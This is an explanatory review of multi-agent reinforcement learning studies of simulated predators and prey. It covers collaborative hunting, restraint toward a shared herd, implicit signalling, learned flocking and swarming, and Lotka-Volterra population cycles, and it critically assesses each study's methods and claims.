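The game also produces hardly any autocurriculum. Predator and prey can only set each other new challenges if the best way to hunt depends on how the prey flees, and here the predator nearly always does best by heading right, whatever the prey does. Each agent would probably have learned much the same from an opponent that moved at random.

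### When predators divide the work

In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) studied when collaborative hunting would emerge by giving one to three predators 30 seconds to touch a single prey in a flat square without obstacles. Biologists use this term for hunts in which predators take complementary roles, as when one lion chases and another blocks the escape route. They have also reported it in birds, reptiles and fish, although many researchers have thought that it requires a large brain and advanced cognition.

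The predators and prey all learned at the same time, each with its own network. A predator gained a point for a catch and lost one for leaving the square. The prey lost a point for being caught or leaving the square. The researchers varied the number of predators, their acceleration (120, 100 or 80 per cent of the prey's) and whether a catch rewarded every predator or only the one that made it.

A lone predator that could accelerate at least as fast as the prey succeeded in about 99 per cent of episodes. When predators could accelerate only 80 per cent as fast as the prey, a lone one rarely succeeded, and each additional predator improved the odds.

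Larger groups would succeed more often even if their members ignored each other, so Tsutsui and colleagues calculated how often independent predators would succeed. If a lone predator succeeds with probability H, at least one of n independent predators succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − H)ⁿ. If H were 10 per cent, two would succeed 19 per cent of the time and three 27 per cent. Groups of slow predators far exceeded this prediction, except for pairs in which each predator was rewarded only for its own catches.

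To identify roles, the researchers mapped where each agent spent its time and correlated each predator's map with the prey's. A predator that follows the prey everywhere has a correlation close to 1.

| Slow predators | Who gets the reward | Correlation of each predator's map with the prey's |
|---|---|---|
| One | The predator | 0.95 |
| Two | Only the one that makes the catch | 0.83 and 0.78 |
| Two | Both | 0.65 and 0.01 |
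| Three | Only the one that makes the catch | 0.41, 0.56 and 0.45 |
| Three | All | 0.17, 0.54 and 0.03 |

In the pair that shared rewards, one predator chased while the other kept to a few places and blocked the prey's path. In one example, this pair caught the prey in three seconds from a starting position where the pair that didn't share failed to catch it in the full 30 seconds. A likely reason is that blocking mostly helps the partner make the catch, which earns the blocker nothing unless they share.

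With three predators, sharing made little difference to success. Even predators that didn't share sometimes trapped the prey between another predator and the edge of the square. A reviewer questioned whether this counted as cooperation. In their published reply, Tsutsui and colleagues call it a more limited form and compare it to groupers and moray eels, which hunt together but don't share their catches. Clear roles therefore appeared when the prey was hard to catch alone and every predator benefited from a catch.

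These results call for caution for two reasons. The predators apparently each received the full point when they shared, whereas animals that share a carcass each get less of it. The ten random seeds also changed only the starting positions, so the results seem to come from one training run per condition, and another run might have produced different roles.

*Exploration of Learning Process in Cooperative Hunting with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a short conference abstract by the same team, reports that a predator in a pair suddenly switched roles during training, while trios exchanged roles more flexibly. Hunting success could oscillate whether or not the roles were stable, but without matches between early and late agents, it is unclear whether this was an arms race or a strategy cycle.

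The 2024 study also tested the predators against unfamiliar prey. Ten young men controlled the prey with a joystick for 50 episodes in each of the five conditions with slow predators. Success again rose with the number of predators. Lone predators sometimes behaved oddly against people, for example by staying in one place, but groups rarely did. The groups' skills therefore weren't limited to the prey they had trained with. The test was fairly easy, though, because the human players escaped less often than the trained prey.

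### Do the hunters need a model of each other?

Each predator's network takes in the current positions and velocities and outputs a value for each possible action. It has no built-in component for inferring what a partner intends. Training also does little to encourage planning far ahead, because with ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.9, a catch three seconds away is worth only 0.04 points.

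Tsutsui and colleagues examined the activity in the network's last hidden layers to see what it had learned. They used t-SNE, which plots complicated patterns as points on a flat map, with similar patterns close together. The points were arranged by each predator's distance from the prey only when the pair shared the reward. The network's inputs included positions but not the partner's distance from the prey, so the network must have computed that distance.

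The researchers then hand-coded a pair of predators with rules based on these distances. Whichever predator was closer to the prey chased it. When the first predator was farther away, it took a shortcut or approached the prey. When the second was farther away, it went to a fixed spot in the upper or lower half of the square and waited. This pair behaved much like the trained one, which suggests that a few simple rules are enough to produce this behavior.

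Tsutsui and colleagues originally claimed that the hunters hunted without high-level cognition such as modelling what other agents can do. The reviewers objected that a network may contain an implicit model of its partner even if nobody built one in. The researchers agreed that this was hard to rule out and narrowed their claim to the absence of anything like theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. They also stopped describing the distances as the mechanism behind the decisions, because they had shown only a correlation.

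One reviewer suggested looking for an implicit model by checking whether a simple classifier can read information about the partner from the network. Another pointed out that a causal claim would require altering the network's internal signals and observing whether its decisions change. The study shows that collaboration can emerge from a learning method with no built-in model of other minds, but not that lions or chimpanzees hunt without such a model, since the same behaviour can have simple or complex causes.

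### Sparing the herd

In *A Sustainable Ecosystem through Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ritz, Ratke and colleagues, 2021), each prey is worth 10 points, split equally among the predators that are close enough when one of them catches it. The prey reproduce when no predator is in view, enough time has passed since they last reproduced, and the herd is below its maximum size. The predators can therefore live off the herd or wipe it out.

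Predators that share prey face an endogenous challenge, like herders on a shared pasture, because one that spares an animal may lose it to another.

Suppose sparing the last prey would eventually bring in 60 points, which the predators would share equally. With two predators, each would get 30, so neither should kill the prey for an immediate 10 unless the other is about to. With six, each would get only 10 and gain nothing by waiting. With twelve, each would get 5 and do better by killing the prey. Restraint between two predators is therefore weak evidence that larger groups would hold back.

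Ritz and colleagues trained up to three predators, each of which learned separately and received no reward for restraint. In a demonstration with two predators and at most six prey, the predators at first couldn't hunt, and all the prey survived. Then they learned to hunt well and killed all the prey. Finally, they learned to keep about two prey alive until the end of the episode, alternating between waiting and hunting instead of always moving at full speed as before.

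The prey fled by a fixed rule, so the predators created the new problem by becoming good hunters. The team had already shown that a lone predator can learn to preserve a herd, so rivalry isn't necessary for this. Ritz and colleagues suspect that their predators learned to avoid running out of prey because that ends all future rewards, whichever predator makes the last kill. Learning this requires no reasoning about the other predators.

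The outcome depended mainly on the size of the herd at the start and on how long a predator could survive before its first catch. Restraint was most common when the herd was small and the survival time long. With a large herd, the predators face the trade-off between present and future catches much later, because the herd takes so long to deplete. When the herd was small and the survival time short, the predators showed no restraint, because they had to eat immediately or starve. The paper emphasises that restraint can emerge under the threat of starvation, but its results also show that a severe threat prevents it.

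An episode counts as successful restraint if between one and ten prey are alive at the end, so predators that are just bad at hunting can also pass.

The researchers also tested whether the predators would hunt together. They slowed the predators down and removed the walls, so that a single predator could no longer corner its prey. In runs that started with five prey, both predators were close enough to share the points for 99 per cent of catches at the lowest speed and the largest sharing distance, but for only 40 per cent at the highest speed and the smallest distance. A predator that stays nearby without helping still receives half the points, so part of this difference arises because more bystanders count as partners when the distance is larger.

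A high rate of shared catches can also hide failure. When the slowest predators had only 500 steps to make their first catch, nearly all of their few catches were shared, but they failed to catch anything or to preserve the herd in 88 to 96 per cent of episodes. Cooperation was harder for three predators. Even in the best setting, all three were present at no more than 59 per cent of catches.

### Coordination without messages

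None of these predators could send messages, but they could see each other move. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2020) note in *Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems* that wolves and dolphins call to each other to locate prey, but stop calling during the hunt and instead adjust their movements to those of the group. The researchers regard this adjustment as a simple form of communication in which an animal's position is the signal.

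In their experiments, three predators chase one prey across a square whose opposite edges connect, so the prey can't run away forever. The prey does not learn. It always takes the heading θ that minimises

Σ (1/rᵢ) cos(θ − θᵢ),

where rᵢ is the distance to predator i and θᵢ is its direction. The cosine is 1 if the prey heads straight for that predator and −1 if it heads directly away, and closer predators count for more. If the predators are equally far away to the east, north and west, the prey runs south.

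In *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021), Grupen, Lee and Selman compared four kinds of predator while making them slower and slower.

| Predators | Do they use their teammates' positions? | When they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, run straight at the prey | No | Once they are no faster than the prey |
| Hand-written, surround the prey | Yes | At 80 per cent of the prey's speed |
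| Trained without seeing teammates | No | At 80 per cent of the prey's speed |
| Trained with a view of teammates | Yes | Still succeed at 50 per cent |

The predators that couldn't see their teammates learned fixed roles, each always attacking from the same side. This stopped working once the prey was clearly faster. The predators that could see each other also had preferred sides, but they adjusted their positions as they closed in. Occasionally they moved away from the prey to keep the formation.

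This comparison is the best evidence that the predators coordinated by watching each other. The failure of the surrounding strategy is weaker evidence. In 2020 Grupen and colleagues described that strategy as lacking this kind of communication and took its failure as evidence that communication was needed. A year later they classified it as communicating, since it uses the teammates' positions. Its failure therefore shows that the learned strategy is better, but not that communication is the reason.

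The researchers also measured how much one predator's action reveals about a teammate's next action. The measure is 0 bits if the action reveals nothing and 1 bit if it settles a choice between two equally likely options. Predators that could see each other reached 0.375 bits per step, compared with at most 0.15 for the others. But the measure also rose slightly for very slow predators that ran straight at the prey and ignored their teammates, because their movements briefly formed a triangle around the prey that looked like teamwork. Grupen and colleagues call this "phantom coordination", and it may also account for some of the 0.375 bits.

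The predators needed help to learn this. Those that started out slower than the prey never caught any, which is the bootstrap problem. The researchers therefore made the predators 20 per cent faster than the prey at first and gradually slowed them down. Early in training, they also had the predators run straight at the prey to gain experience. Neither measure worked alone. Because people designed this sequence, it is a curriculum but not an autocurriculum. Tsutsui and colleagues' slow predators needed no such schedule, perhaps because their prey started untrained too. Their smaller handicap and their ability to use the edges of the square may also have helped.

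Predators that learn to work together don't always surround their prey. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes simulated drones that learn to chase another drone, which is also learning.

In this 2026 study, one pursuer speeds up to make the first attempt while two others approach more slowly, ready to try if the first misses. Staggering the attempts reduces the risk of a collision. The pursuers rarely encircle the target, possibly because it has to stay within a small space and they can catch it without surrounding it.

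### Fixed numbers and familiar opponents

The predators in these experiments do not reproduce, so a successful hunting strategy cannot spread through offspring, and the predator population cannot outgrow its food supply. If Ritz and colleagues' predators wipe out the herd, they lose future rewards, but the next episode starts with a new herd and the same predators. To find out how many predators a herd can support, researchers need populations whose size can change.

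Small groups also offer little variety. If one predator in a group of three uses a strategy, a third of the group already uses it, so the strategy can't be rare in the way a new type of parasite or host can. The prey vary even less. Grupen and colleagues' prey always follows the same formula, and Tsutsui and colleagues' predators trained against a single learning opponent. The human players in Tsutsui and colleagues' study were the only unfamiliar prey that any of these predators faced.

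## Prey that learn to flock

A lone prey can only run, but prey in a group can also stay close together. Biologists have long thought that starlings, herring and sheep do this partly because of predators. The best-known computer model of flocking, Craig Reynolds's "boids" of 1987, has no predators. Each simulated bird steers towards the average position of its neighbours (cohesion), matches their average heading (alignment) and avoids crowding them (separation). These rules produce lifelike flocks but don't explain why an animal would follow them.

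In *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, Li, Li and Zhao (2023) trained predators and prey together without rewarding grouping, and the prey formed flocks. The agents learned by reinforcement learning and did not reproduce, despite the word "evolve" in the title. The title's claim that survival pressure is "sufficient" to produce swarming is harder to justify.

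### Three predators and ten prey

The main experiment takes place in a square arena 2 metres across whose opposite edges connect. Three predators and ten prey can accelerate forwards and turn, and they push each other apart when they collide. They all have the same top speed, and a half-turn takes more than six seconds of a ten-second episode.

For every time step in which a predator touches a prey, the predator receives +1 and the prey −1. The prey stays in the game after a catch, so it can lose points repeatedly. Li and colleagues compare this to a predator feeding on its prey until the two separate. Both species also lose points for moving, equal to 0.1 times the turning rate plus 0.01 times the acceleration. At the maximum turning rate listed in the paper, a prey loses as many points from twenty steps of turning as from one step of contact.

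Each agent observes its own position, velocity and heading, and the relative positions and headings of up to six prey and six predators, nearest first. The limit of six comes from a field study of starlings, which found that each bird responds to about six neighbours. It also keeps the number of inputs to the neural network constant, so a policy trained with ten prey can run unchanged with 50. Li and colleagues increased the number of prey to 50 to make the flocks easier to see.

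### One pair of networks for each species

All the prey share one actor (the network that chooses actions) and one critic, and the predators share another pair. Members of a species still behave differently because they observe different things. They pool their experience in a common memory, which the training program samples at random.

The learning algorithm is a modified version of multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG). "Deterministic" means that the actor outputs one turning rate and one acceleration instead of a set of probabilities. The program adds random noise during training so that the agents try other actions. As in the two walkers' Q-learning, the program moves each estimate of future reward, here the critic's, towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next step. The discount factor is 0.95, and slowly updated copies of the networks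 supply the next step's value, which keeps the target from shifting too quickly. For example, if a prey touches a predator and receives a reward of −1, and the estimate from the next step onwards is −4, the target is −1 + 0.95 × (−4) = −4.8. If the critic's estimate was −3, training lowers it. The program then adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimates from the critic.

In the original MADDPG, the critic receives the observations and actions of all agents. Li and colleagues gave it only what a single agent can observe, which is all an animal would have. The hide-and-seek agents never got past the third of their six stages with a restricted critic, but Li and colleagues' prey still learned to flock.

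The shared networks matter more because every change in the policy applies to all ten prey at once, so no prey can learn to leave the flock while the others stay. In *Aquarium*, Kölle, Erpelding and colleagues (2024) trained prey to evade a predator and found that prey with shared parameters coordinated better and learned from less experience than prey that learned individually. Ten prey with separate networks might therefore flock less readily, or not at all.

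### Measuring a flock

One of the two measures Li and colleagues use is sparsity, the average distance from each prey to the nearest other prey, divided by the largest possible distance in the arena (about 1.41 metres). Lower sparsity means a denser group.

Alignment is cos(φ/2), where φ is the angle between a prey's heading and that of its nearest neighbour. Identical headings give 1, headings 60 degrees apart give cos 30° ≈ 0.87, and opposite headings give 0. Random headings give an average alignment of 2/π, or about 0.64, so a value of 0.65 indicates no flocking.

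The table shows the averages over whole episodes, at the start and after about 2,000 episodes of training.

| Condition | Sparsity | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 0.65 |
| Three predators, equal top speeds | 19% | 0.82 |
| Predators faster, 5 to 3 | 18% | 0.85 |
| Prey faster, 5 to 3 | 17% | – |
| Agents see only a third as far | 20.5% | 0.75 |

In the main condition, each prey ended up only about 4 centimetres closer to its nearest neighbour. The averages understate the effect because they include the start of each episode, when the prey are in random positions. Within an episode, trained prey reached a sparsity of about 15 per cent and an alignment of 0.96, which corresponds to headings about 33 degrees apart. Those runs presumably used about ten prey, since 50 prey in random positions would have a sparsity of about 10 per cent.

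Because both measures use only the nearest neighbour, flocks that travel in different directions don't cancel each other out. But five separate pairs could score as well as one flock of ten. The evidence for larger groups is mainly images of 50 prey moving in several flocks.

Li and colleagues say that training continued until neither side could gain by changing its policy, which would mean that the autocurriculum stopped. They did not test agents from late in training against earlier ones, so it is unclear how much better the prey became at escaping.

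### Taking the predators away

When Li and colleagues trained the prey without predators, sparsity and alignment stayed at their starting values. The connected edges, collisions and movement penalties were therefore not enough on their own to produce flocking. With one predator instead of three, flocking emerged slightly more slowly.

The penalties could still contribute to flocking once predators are present. Turning is heavily penalized, so prey that happen to be on parallel courses have a reason to stay on them. The study doesn't report a run with predators but no penalties, which would have tested this.

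In a second control, Li and colleagues removed the predators after training to test whether the prey were flocking or only fleeing in the same direction, which they call herding. The prey still aligned with each other, and the researchers took this as evidence that flocking was a learned strategy.

This control has two weaknesses. The program fills the inputs for absent predators with zeros, but a relative position of zero also describes a predator at the prey's exact location. The prey had trained with three predators always in view, so these inputs were unfamiliar and did not signal safety. Each prey also observes its own absolute heading. If the shared policy had learned to head north-east when it received zeros, the prey would align without responding to each other.

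Mi, Li and colleagues (2026), a team that included all three researchers, found in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* that without predators the prey stayed aligned but no longer drew closer together. The prey also aligned when retrained without information about their neighbours' headings, so unlike boids, they don't need to copy each other's headings. Removing information about relative positions eliminated the coordination, but the paper doesn't specify whether this hid the neighbours, the predators or both.

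### Where the prey were heading

To find out where the prey were heading, Mi and colleagues placed a virtual prey at every point in the arena and recorded which way the policy would turn it. The real agents could not see the virtual prey, so it did not affect their behavior. The maps showed that prey headed for the lines where the two nearest predators were equally far away, then moved along those lines. These lines are the boundaries of a Voronoi diagram, which divides an area according to which predator is closest.

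Suppose two predators stand 10 metres apart on a line, with two prey between them, one 3 metres from the first predator and the other 2 metres from the second. If each prey moves away from the nearer predator until the other is just as close, both end up in the middle and form a group, although neither was attracted to the other. In the experiments, the nearest predator's position influenced the prey's turning more than any other input.

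A single predator can have a similar effect in an arena with connected edges, because prey that run far enough away approach it again from the other side. Hahn, Phan and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, held a predator in one place and found that trained prey gathered as far from it as possible and circled there.

These results support Li and colleagues' own hypothesis that predators squeeze the prey together and line them up. The grouping is still emergent, but the prey may have learned only where to run, and the shape of the arena may have caused much of the grouping. A test in a very large arena, where prey could keep running without returning to the same predators, would help separate the effects of learning from those of the arena's shape.

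In a closed arena, the prey flocked and gathered along the edges, but when they were penalised 0.1 for touching a wall, they swirled in a circle. To speed up learning in these runs, Li and colleagues replaced the learning predators with scripted ones that headed straight for the nearest prey, so the swirling did not require co-evolution. Mi and colleagues later found that trained prey kept swirling without information about the predators' direction, and that the critic gave lower values to positions near the walls. Swirling seems to be mainly a way to keep moving without hitting a wall, so survival pressure alone doesn't explain it.

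### When flocks confuse predators

Li and colleagues also describe three predator behaviours that biologists know from real hunts. In one scene, a predator chased a prey until it joined a flock, then slowed down and stopped for a while, as if confused about which prey to follow. Predators also drove into the middle of a flock to scatter it and then chased isolated prey, and they often caught prey at the flock's edge.

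The study illustrates these behaviours with individual scenes and does not report how common they were. A predator that slows down might be confused, but it might also be saving energy because a catch has become less likely. The researchers did not compare how often predators caught flocking and scattered prey, so they did not show that flocking protected the prey.

Olson, Hintze and colleagues (2012), in *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior*, tested the effect of confusion by building it into the rules of a simulation. One predator hunted 50 prey, and both sides evolved for 1,200 generations. The predator moved three times as fast as the prey. Its chance of success in an attack was 1/A, where A is the number of visible prey in a small area around the target, including the target itself. An attack therefore always killed a lone prey, but killed a prey with four visible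 neighbours only 20 per cent of the time.

The researchers ran the experiment 180 times with this rule and 180 times without it.

| | With confusion | Without confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of prey nearby | 12.48 | 0.69 |
| Prey alive at the end, out of 50 | 34.7 | 25.5 |

Prey formed cohesive swarms in 70 per cent of the runs in which predators could become confused, and in none of the others. The swarms attracted more attacks, but so many of these failed that more prey survived. The predators evolved to attack the edges, where fewer prey were in view. When the researchers narrowed the predators' field of view from 180 to 60 degrees, they could see too few prey at once to become confused, and swarming disappeared.

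The evolved prey ignored the predator and reacted only to each other, whereas Mi and colleagues found that responses to the predator mattered most. All 50 prey in a simulation were clones, and selection depended on how well the whole group survived, so the result doesn't show that selfish prey would choose to swarm. The same limit applies to Li and colleagues' work, which used shared networks.

### Is survival pressure enough?

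Without the confusion rule, Olson and colleagues' prey scattered, even though they were still under pressure to survive and their predators were still adapting. Olson, Knoester and Adami (2013) found a similar result in *Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack*, where each prey's success depended on its own survival. When attacks on crowded prey were less likely to succeed, prey that evolved alongside predators had an average of 26.2 neighbours nearby. Without that rule, they had an average of 3.9 and remained dispersed even after 10,000 generations.

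Survival pressure is therefore not sufficient for swarming in general, although Li and colleagues showed that it can be in their arena, with shared networks, slow turning, penalties for movement and predators of similar speed. Predators are not necessary either. In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues, 2026), agents rewarded only for finding food gathered together once they could see far enough to follow others that had just found some.

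Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies define a swarm. The 2013 paper treats five or fewer neighbours as no grouping, although its 100 prey would have only about one each if placed at random. Li and colleagues count a much smaller change as swarming. The mechanisms also seem to differ. Prey in the 2013 study swarmed only if the predators were faster, whereas Li and colleagues' prey formed their densest groups when they were faster than the predators.

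Even a stable flock may not be the best arrangement for its members. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Swarms*, Hahn, Phan and colleagues mixed prey that had learned to flock with prey that always turned directly away from the predator. The predator followed a fixed rule and chose at random among nearby prey, so the setup itself gave prey some protection when others were near. The table gives average survival times in steps for groups of ten.

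| Flocking prey | Prey that turn away | Survival of flocking prey | Survival of prey that turn away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 517 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 561 | 415 |
| 4 | 6 | 614 | 642 |
| 0 | 10 | – | 183 |

When all ten prey flock, one that leaves survives 415 steps instead of 517, so the flock is a Nash equilibrium. Yet both kinds of prey live longer in the group of four and six than when all ten flock. The result also depends on the size of the arena. When its sides were twice as long, ten prey that all turned away did better than ten that all flocked.

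### Predators that never adapt

Fixed predators let researchers isolate the effect of one hunting method at a time. In another part of their 2013 study, Olson and colleagues removed prey according to set patterns. Prey evolved cohesive swarms in fewer than 1,000 generations when attacks always came from outside the group, but took more than 5,000 when attacks came at random locations. Swarming did not evolve when the outside attacks were combined with frequent attacks on the densest part of the group.

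van Haren, Hoogen and Pattavina (2026), in *Boids of a Feather Flock Together*, gave 100 prey the three boid rules and three ways of escaping: turning sideways, moving directly away and wiggling. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the weight of each of these six tendencies for the whole group. Flocking was therefore available from the start, and evolution only had to decide how much of it to use. A single predator, 2.5 times as fast as the prey, followed one of four strategies throughout a run. The researchers ran five trials of 30 generations for each strategy.

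When the predator aimed at the centre of the group, nearly all the prey survived from the first generation because the centre was usually empty, so they had little left to learn. Predators that chased a random prey or the one farthest from the centre caught more, and the prey mostly kept their formation.

Chasing the nearest prey was the predator's most effective strategy. At first fewer than half the prey survived, and survival levelled off at about 60 per cent after ten generations. In three of the five trials, the best prey learned to ignore the predator, keeping their starting formation and moving straight ahead while it ate them one by one. This worked because the predator could catch several prey at once if they bunched together, and the simulation ended before it could eat all of them.

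According to the paper's summary, evolution favoured a weak tendency to move directly away from the predator under all four strategies, but the detailed results show that this tendency became strong when the predator attacked the centre. The weights for the three flocking rules varied so much between trials that the study doesn't identify one best way to flock.

Moving in a straight line works well against a predator whose behavior never changes, but it makes the prey easy to predict. A predator that could learn might find a quicker route through the formation, and the prey would then need a new response. The study did not test this because its predator could not learn. The prey's solution also depended on starting every simulation in the same evenly spaced grid. Prey that started in random positions would have had to spread out first.

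## Predator and prey numbers in large populations

In most of the flocking experiments, the number of predators stayed the same no matter how well they hunted. Where predators can starve and both species can breed, skilled predators may eat nearly all the prey. Most of the predators then starve, the surviving prey multiply, and the remaining predators have plenty to eat again.

The standard model of the cycle in predator and prey numbers dates from the 1920s and leaves out behaviour. Researchers have since found similar cycles among thousands of learning agents, and some have attributed them to learning. These cycles are weak evidence of intelligence because they can occur without it. It is more useful to compare populations that learn with populations that don't.

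### The Lotka-Volterra equations

The Lotka-Volterra equations describe how fast two populations grow or shrink. If p is the number of prey and q the number of predators, then

dp/dt = αp − βpq

dq/dt = δpq − γq

Each left-hand side is the change in a population per unit of time. The terms on the right have the following meanings:

- αp is the growth of the prey population through births. Without predators, it would grow exponentially.
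- βpq is the number of prey that predators catch. It depends on the product of the two populations because any predator can meet any prey, so doubling both populations quadruples the catch.
- δpq is the growth of the predator population that results from eating prey.
- γq is the number of predators that die. Without prey, the predators would gradually disappear.

The model assumes that the prey always have enough food, that the predators' appetite has no limit, and that the animals mix evenly.

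Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning*, fitted these equations to one of their simulations and obtained α = 0.0067, β = 3.75 × 10⁻⁷, δ = 6.11 × 10⁻⁷ and γ = 0.001 per time step. With these values, the prey population stops changing when q = α/β, or about 17,900 predators, and the predator population stops changing when p = γ/δ, or about 1,640 prey. If both populations are at these levels, they stay there. Otherwise they go through four phases.

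| Prey | Predators | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,640 | Below 17,900 | Both increase |
| Above 1,640 | Above 17,900 | Prey decrease, predators increase |
| Below 1,640 | Above 17,900 | Both decrease |
| Below 1,640 | Below 17,900 | Prey increase, predators decrease |

The simulation started in the first phase, with 5,000 prey and 10,000 predators. According to the fitted equations, the prey would initially increase by about 15 per step and the predators by about 21.

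For small swings around the equilibrium, a full cycle takes about 2π/√(αγ), or 2,400 steps. Larger swings take longer. The prey peak when the predators, still increasing, pass 17,900. The predators peak about a quarter of a cycle later, when the prey have fallen to 1,640. Yang and colleagues correctly describe this as a lag of 90 degrees, but they also say that one population peaks when the other is at its lowest. That would require a lag of half a cycle, or about 1,200 steps instead of 600.

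In the equations, the equilibrium number of prey, γ/δ, doesn't depend on the prey's birth rate, so faster breeding leads to more predators but no more prey. When Yang and colleagues raised the birth rate from 0.6 to 1 per cent per step, the fitted equilibrium number of predators rose to about 24,100. The equilibrium number of prey fell to about 1,270 because the fitted values of γ and δ also changed.

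A Lotka-Volterra system does not return to its old cycle after a disturbance. If a disease killed half the prey, both populations would move to a different cycle and stay on it. In a finite population, chance births and deaths constantly disturb the cycle, and the swings could eventually grow large enough to wipe out a species. A simulation that keeps returning to the same cycle after disturbances, known as a limit cycle, must therefore contain something that is not in the equations.

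### Predators that learn and prey that don't

The predators and prey in Yang and colleagues' simulation lived on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. Each predator started with a health of 1, lost 0.01 per step and regained health by eating. A group could catch a prey only if enough of its members were close to it. If several groups qualified, the largest got the prey and its members shared it equally. Joining a large group therefore made a catch more likely but each share smaller.

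All the predators shared one Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, as the two walkers' Q-tables did. It had only two hidden layers of 32 units each. The predators could move in four directions, turn left or right, stand still, and join or leave a group. Each predator had its own five identifying numbers, which the network received as input, so two predators in the same situation could act differently.

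After every step, the program trained the network on what the predators had just experienced and then discarded the data. Most programs that use Q-networks keep a large store of past experience, partly because one agent's consecutive experiences are too similar to learn from. Thousands of predators in different places provide enough variety in a single step. Discarding the data also avoids training on experience from when the other predators behaved differently.

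The prey in *Evolution of a Complex Predator-Prey Ecosystem on Large-scale Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yamada, Shawe-Taylor and Fountas, 2020) moved at random and did not learn. The simulation therefore could not produce an arms race between predators and prey, although the predators did have to adapt to each other and to changes in the number of prey.

Both populations rose and fell in regular cycles that resembled the fitted equations. The cycles continued when Yang and colleagues added a second kind of prey that a predator could catch alone. But the fitted values are hard to reconcile with the rules of the simulation. At the fitted equilibrium, predators would average about one prey each every 1,600 steps, yet a predator that started with full health and ate nothing would starve after 100 steps. One meal may have restored a lot of health, and the program also created new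 predators. Still, the equations probably describe the shape of the curves better than the processes behind them.

The title's "million agents" come from a separate experiment on group hunting. It had 10,000 predators in one version and two million in another, on a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 cells. These predators could not die or reproduce, so the experiment provides no evidence about population cycles. The predators hunted two kinds of prey, "sheep" that only a group could catch and "rabbits" that a predator could catch alone. Whenever one kind ran low, the researchers added the other.

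Right after Yang and colleagues added rabbits, the share of predators in groups fell almost to zero. It rose slightly as the predators ate the rabbits, then jumped when the researchers added sheep. Yang and colleagues interpret this as the population adapting its strategy. But a fixed policy could produce the same pattern if the predators had already learned to hunt alone when rabbits were nearby and in groups when sheep were. The speed of the switch makes this plausible. Repeating the experiment with learning turned off would have shown whether the predators were still learning or just responding to what they saw.

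### Starving among plenty

In the population study, Yang and colleagues also tested predators with learning turned off. They trained predators in the world where prey reproduced at 0.6 per cent per step, then moved them to the one where the rate was 1 per cent. Predators that could still learn adapted after a while, and the cycles continued. Those that could no longer learn died out, and the prey population exploded.

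The researchers attribute this to the predators' policy, which no longer worked well because the predators now met more prey than in training. As the prey multiplied, they filled the empty cells and left the predators hardly any room to form groups. Without predation, 5,000 prey increasing by 1 per cent per step would fill a million cells in only about 530 steps.

This collapse could not happen under the Lotka-Volterra equations, in which more prey always makes the predator population grow faster. The equations assume that a predator's chance of catching a prey it meets does not depend on how crowded the world is. In the simulation, a way of hunting that had worked at one density failed at another, so a change in numbers became what Leibo and colleagues call a challenge.

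Yang and colleagues' test shows that continued learning can save a population when conditions change, since the predators that died out had learned to hunt in a different world. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that individual intelligence is the key to the cycles. The paper does not report what happens when learning is turned off without changing the birth rate, or when the predators have never learned anything. Both tests would be needed to find out whether the cycles themselves depend on learning.

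### When both sides learn

Yamada and colleagues' study comes close to providing both missing tests. They trained predators and prey together on a 600-by-600 grid with connected edges, starting with 1,000 of each. The agents' networks had memory, which helps because each agent sees only its immediate surroundings. A predator killed the nearest prey within the 5-by-5 square around it, at most one per step, and starved if it went too long without eating. Prey died only when a predator caught them.

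The researchers built three environments, which differ mainly in how new agents appear.

| Environment | How new agents appear | Agents that act at random | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each population grows by a fixed percentage per step | Irregular cycles | Regular cycles, or cycles that settle into steady numbers |
| 2 | Two nearby agents of the same species may mate | Prey keep increasing, with no cycles | Cycles that become smaller over time |
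| 3 | As in the first, but offspring inherit physical traits | Attack and resilience both reach about 3.5 | Attack reaches about 5 and resilience about 5.5 |

In the first environment, predators received a point for each catch and prey lost one for being caught. Even agents that acted at random produced cycles, because a predator needs no skill when prey are everywhere. Once the prey became scarce, most of the predators starved and the prey could recover. But the peaks varied in height and came at irregular intervals, and the number of prey often stayed close to zero for a long time.

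With trained agents, the cycles were regular and much smaller, peaking at about 1,200 predators and 800 prey. This is probably because skilled predators can catch enough prey to multiply before the world becomes crowded, which limits the growth of the prey population. If 800 prey are spread evenly over 360,000 cells, a predator will have one within its square only about one time in 18. A predator that moves at random will often starve at that density, while one that can approach prey it sees has a better chance of surviving.

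These curves come from tests run after training. If the networks had stopped changing by then, as is usual in such tests, the populations can cycle regularly without further learning as long as the world stays the same. This fits the narrower reading of the collapse that Yang and colleagues reported.

When Yamada and colleagues used networks from another round of training, the cycles lasted about 10,000 steps, after which the populations stayed nearly constant. The same rules and learning method can therefore lead to either outcome. The researchers acknowledge they can't tell which set of networks is better.

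Mating made the second environment harder for agents that acted at random. Once predators became rare, they seldom met each other and hardly reproduced, while the prey kept multiplying. Trained agents received four points for each offspring and had to balance mating against hunting or escaping, and their populations did go through cycles.

Neither species could disappear permanently in these simulations because the program added at least one new predator and one new prey at every step. This rule makes the populations look more resilient than they would be on their own. Steadily adding animals also tends to dampen cycles, so the rule may have contributed to the stability.

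Yamada and colleagues also used the second environment to test whether the agents had become more skilled, which population curves alone can't show. For each species, they mixed 1,000 agents that acted at random, 1,000 with trained but fixed networks, and 1,000 that kept learning. The random agents soon died out. The prey that kept learning eventually replaced those with fixed networks, while the two kinds of trained predator remained about equally common.

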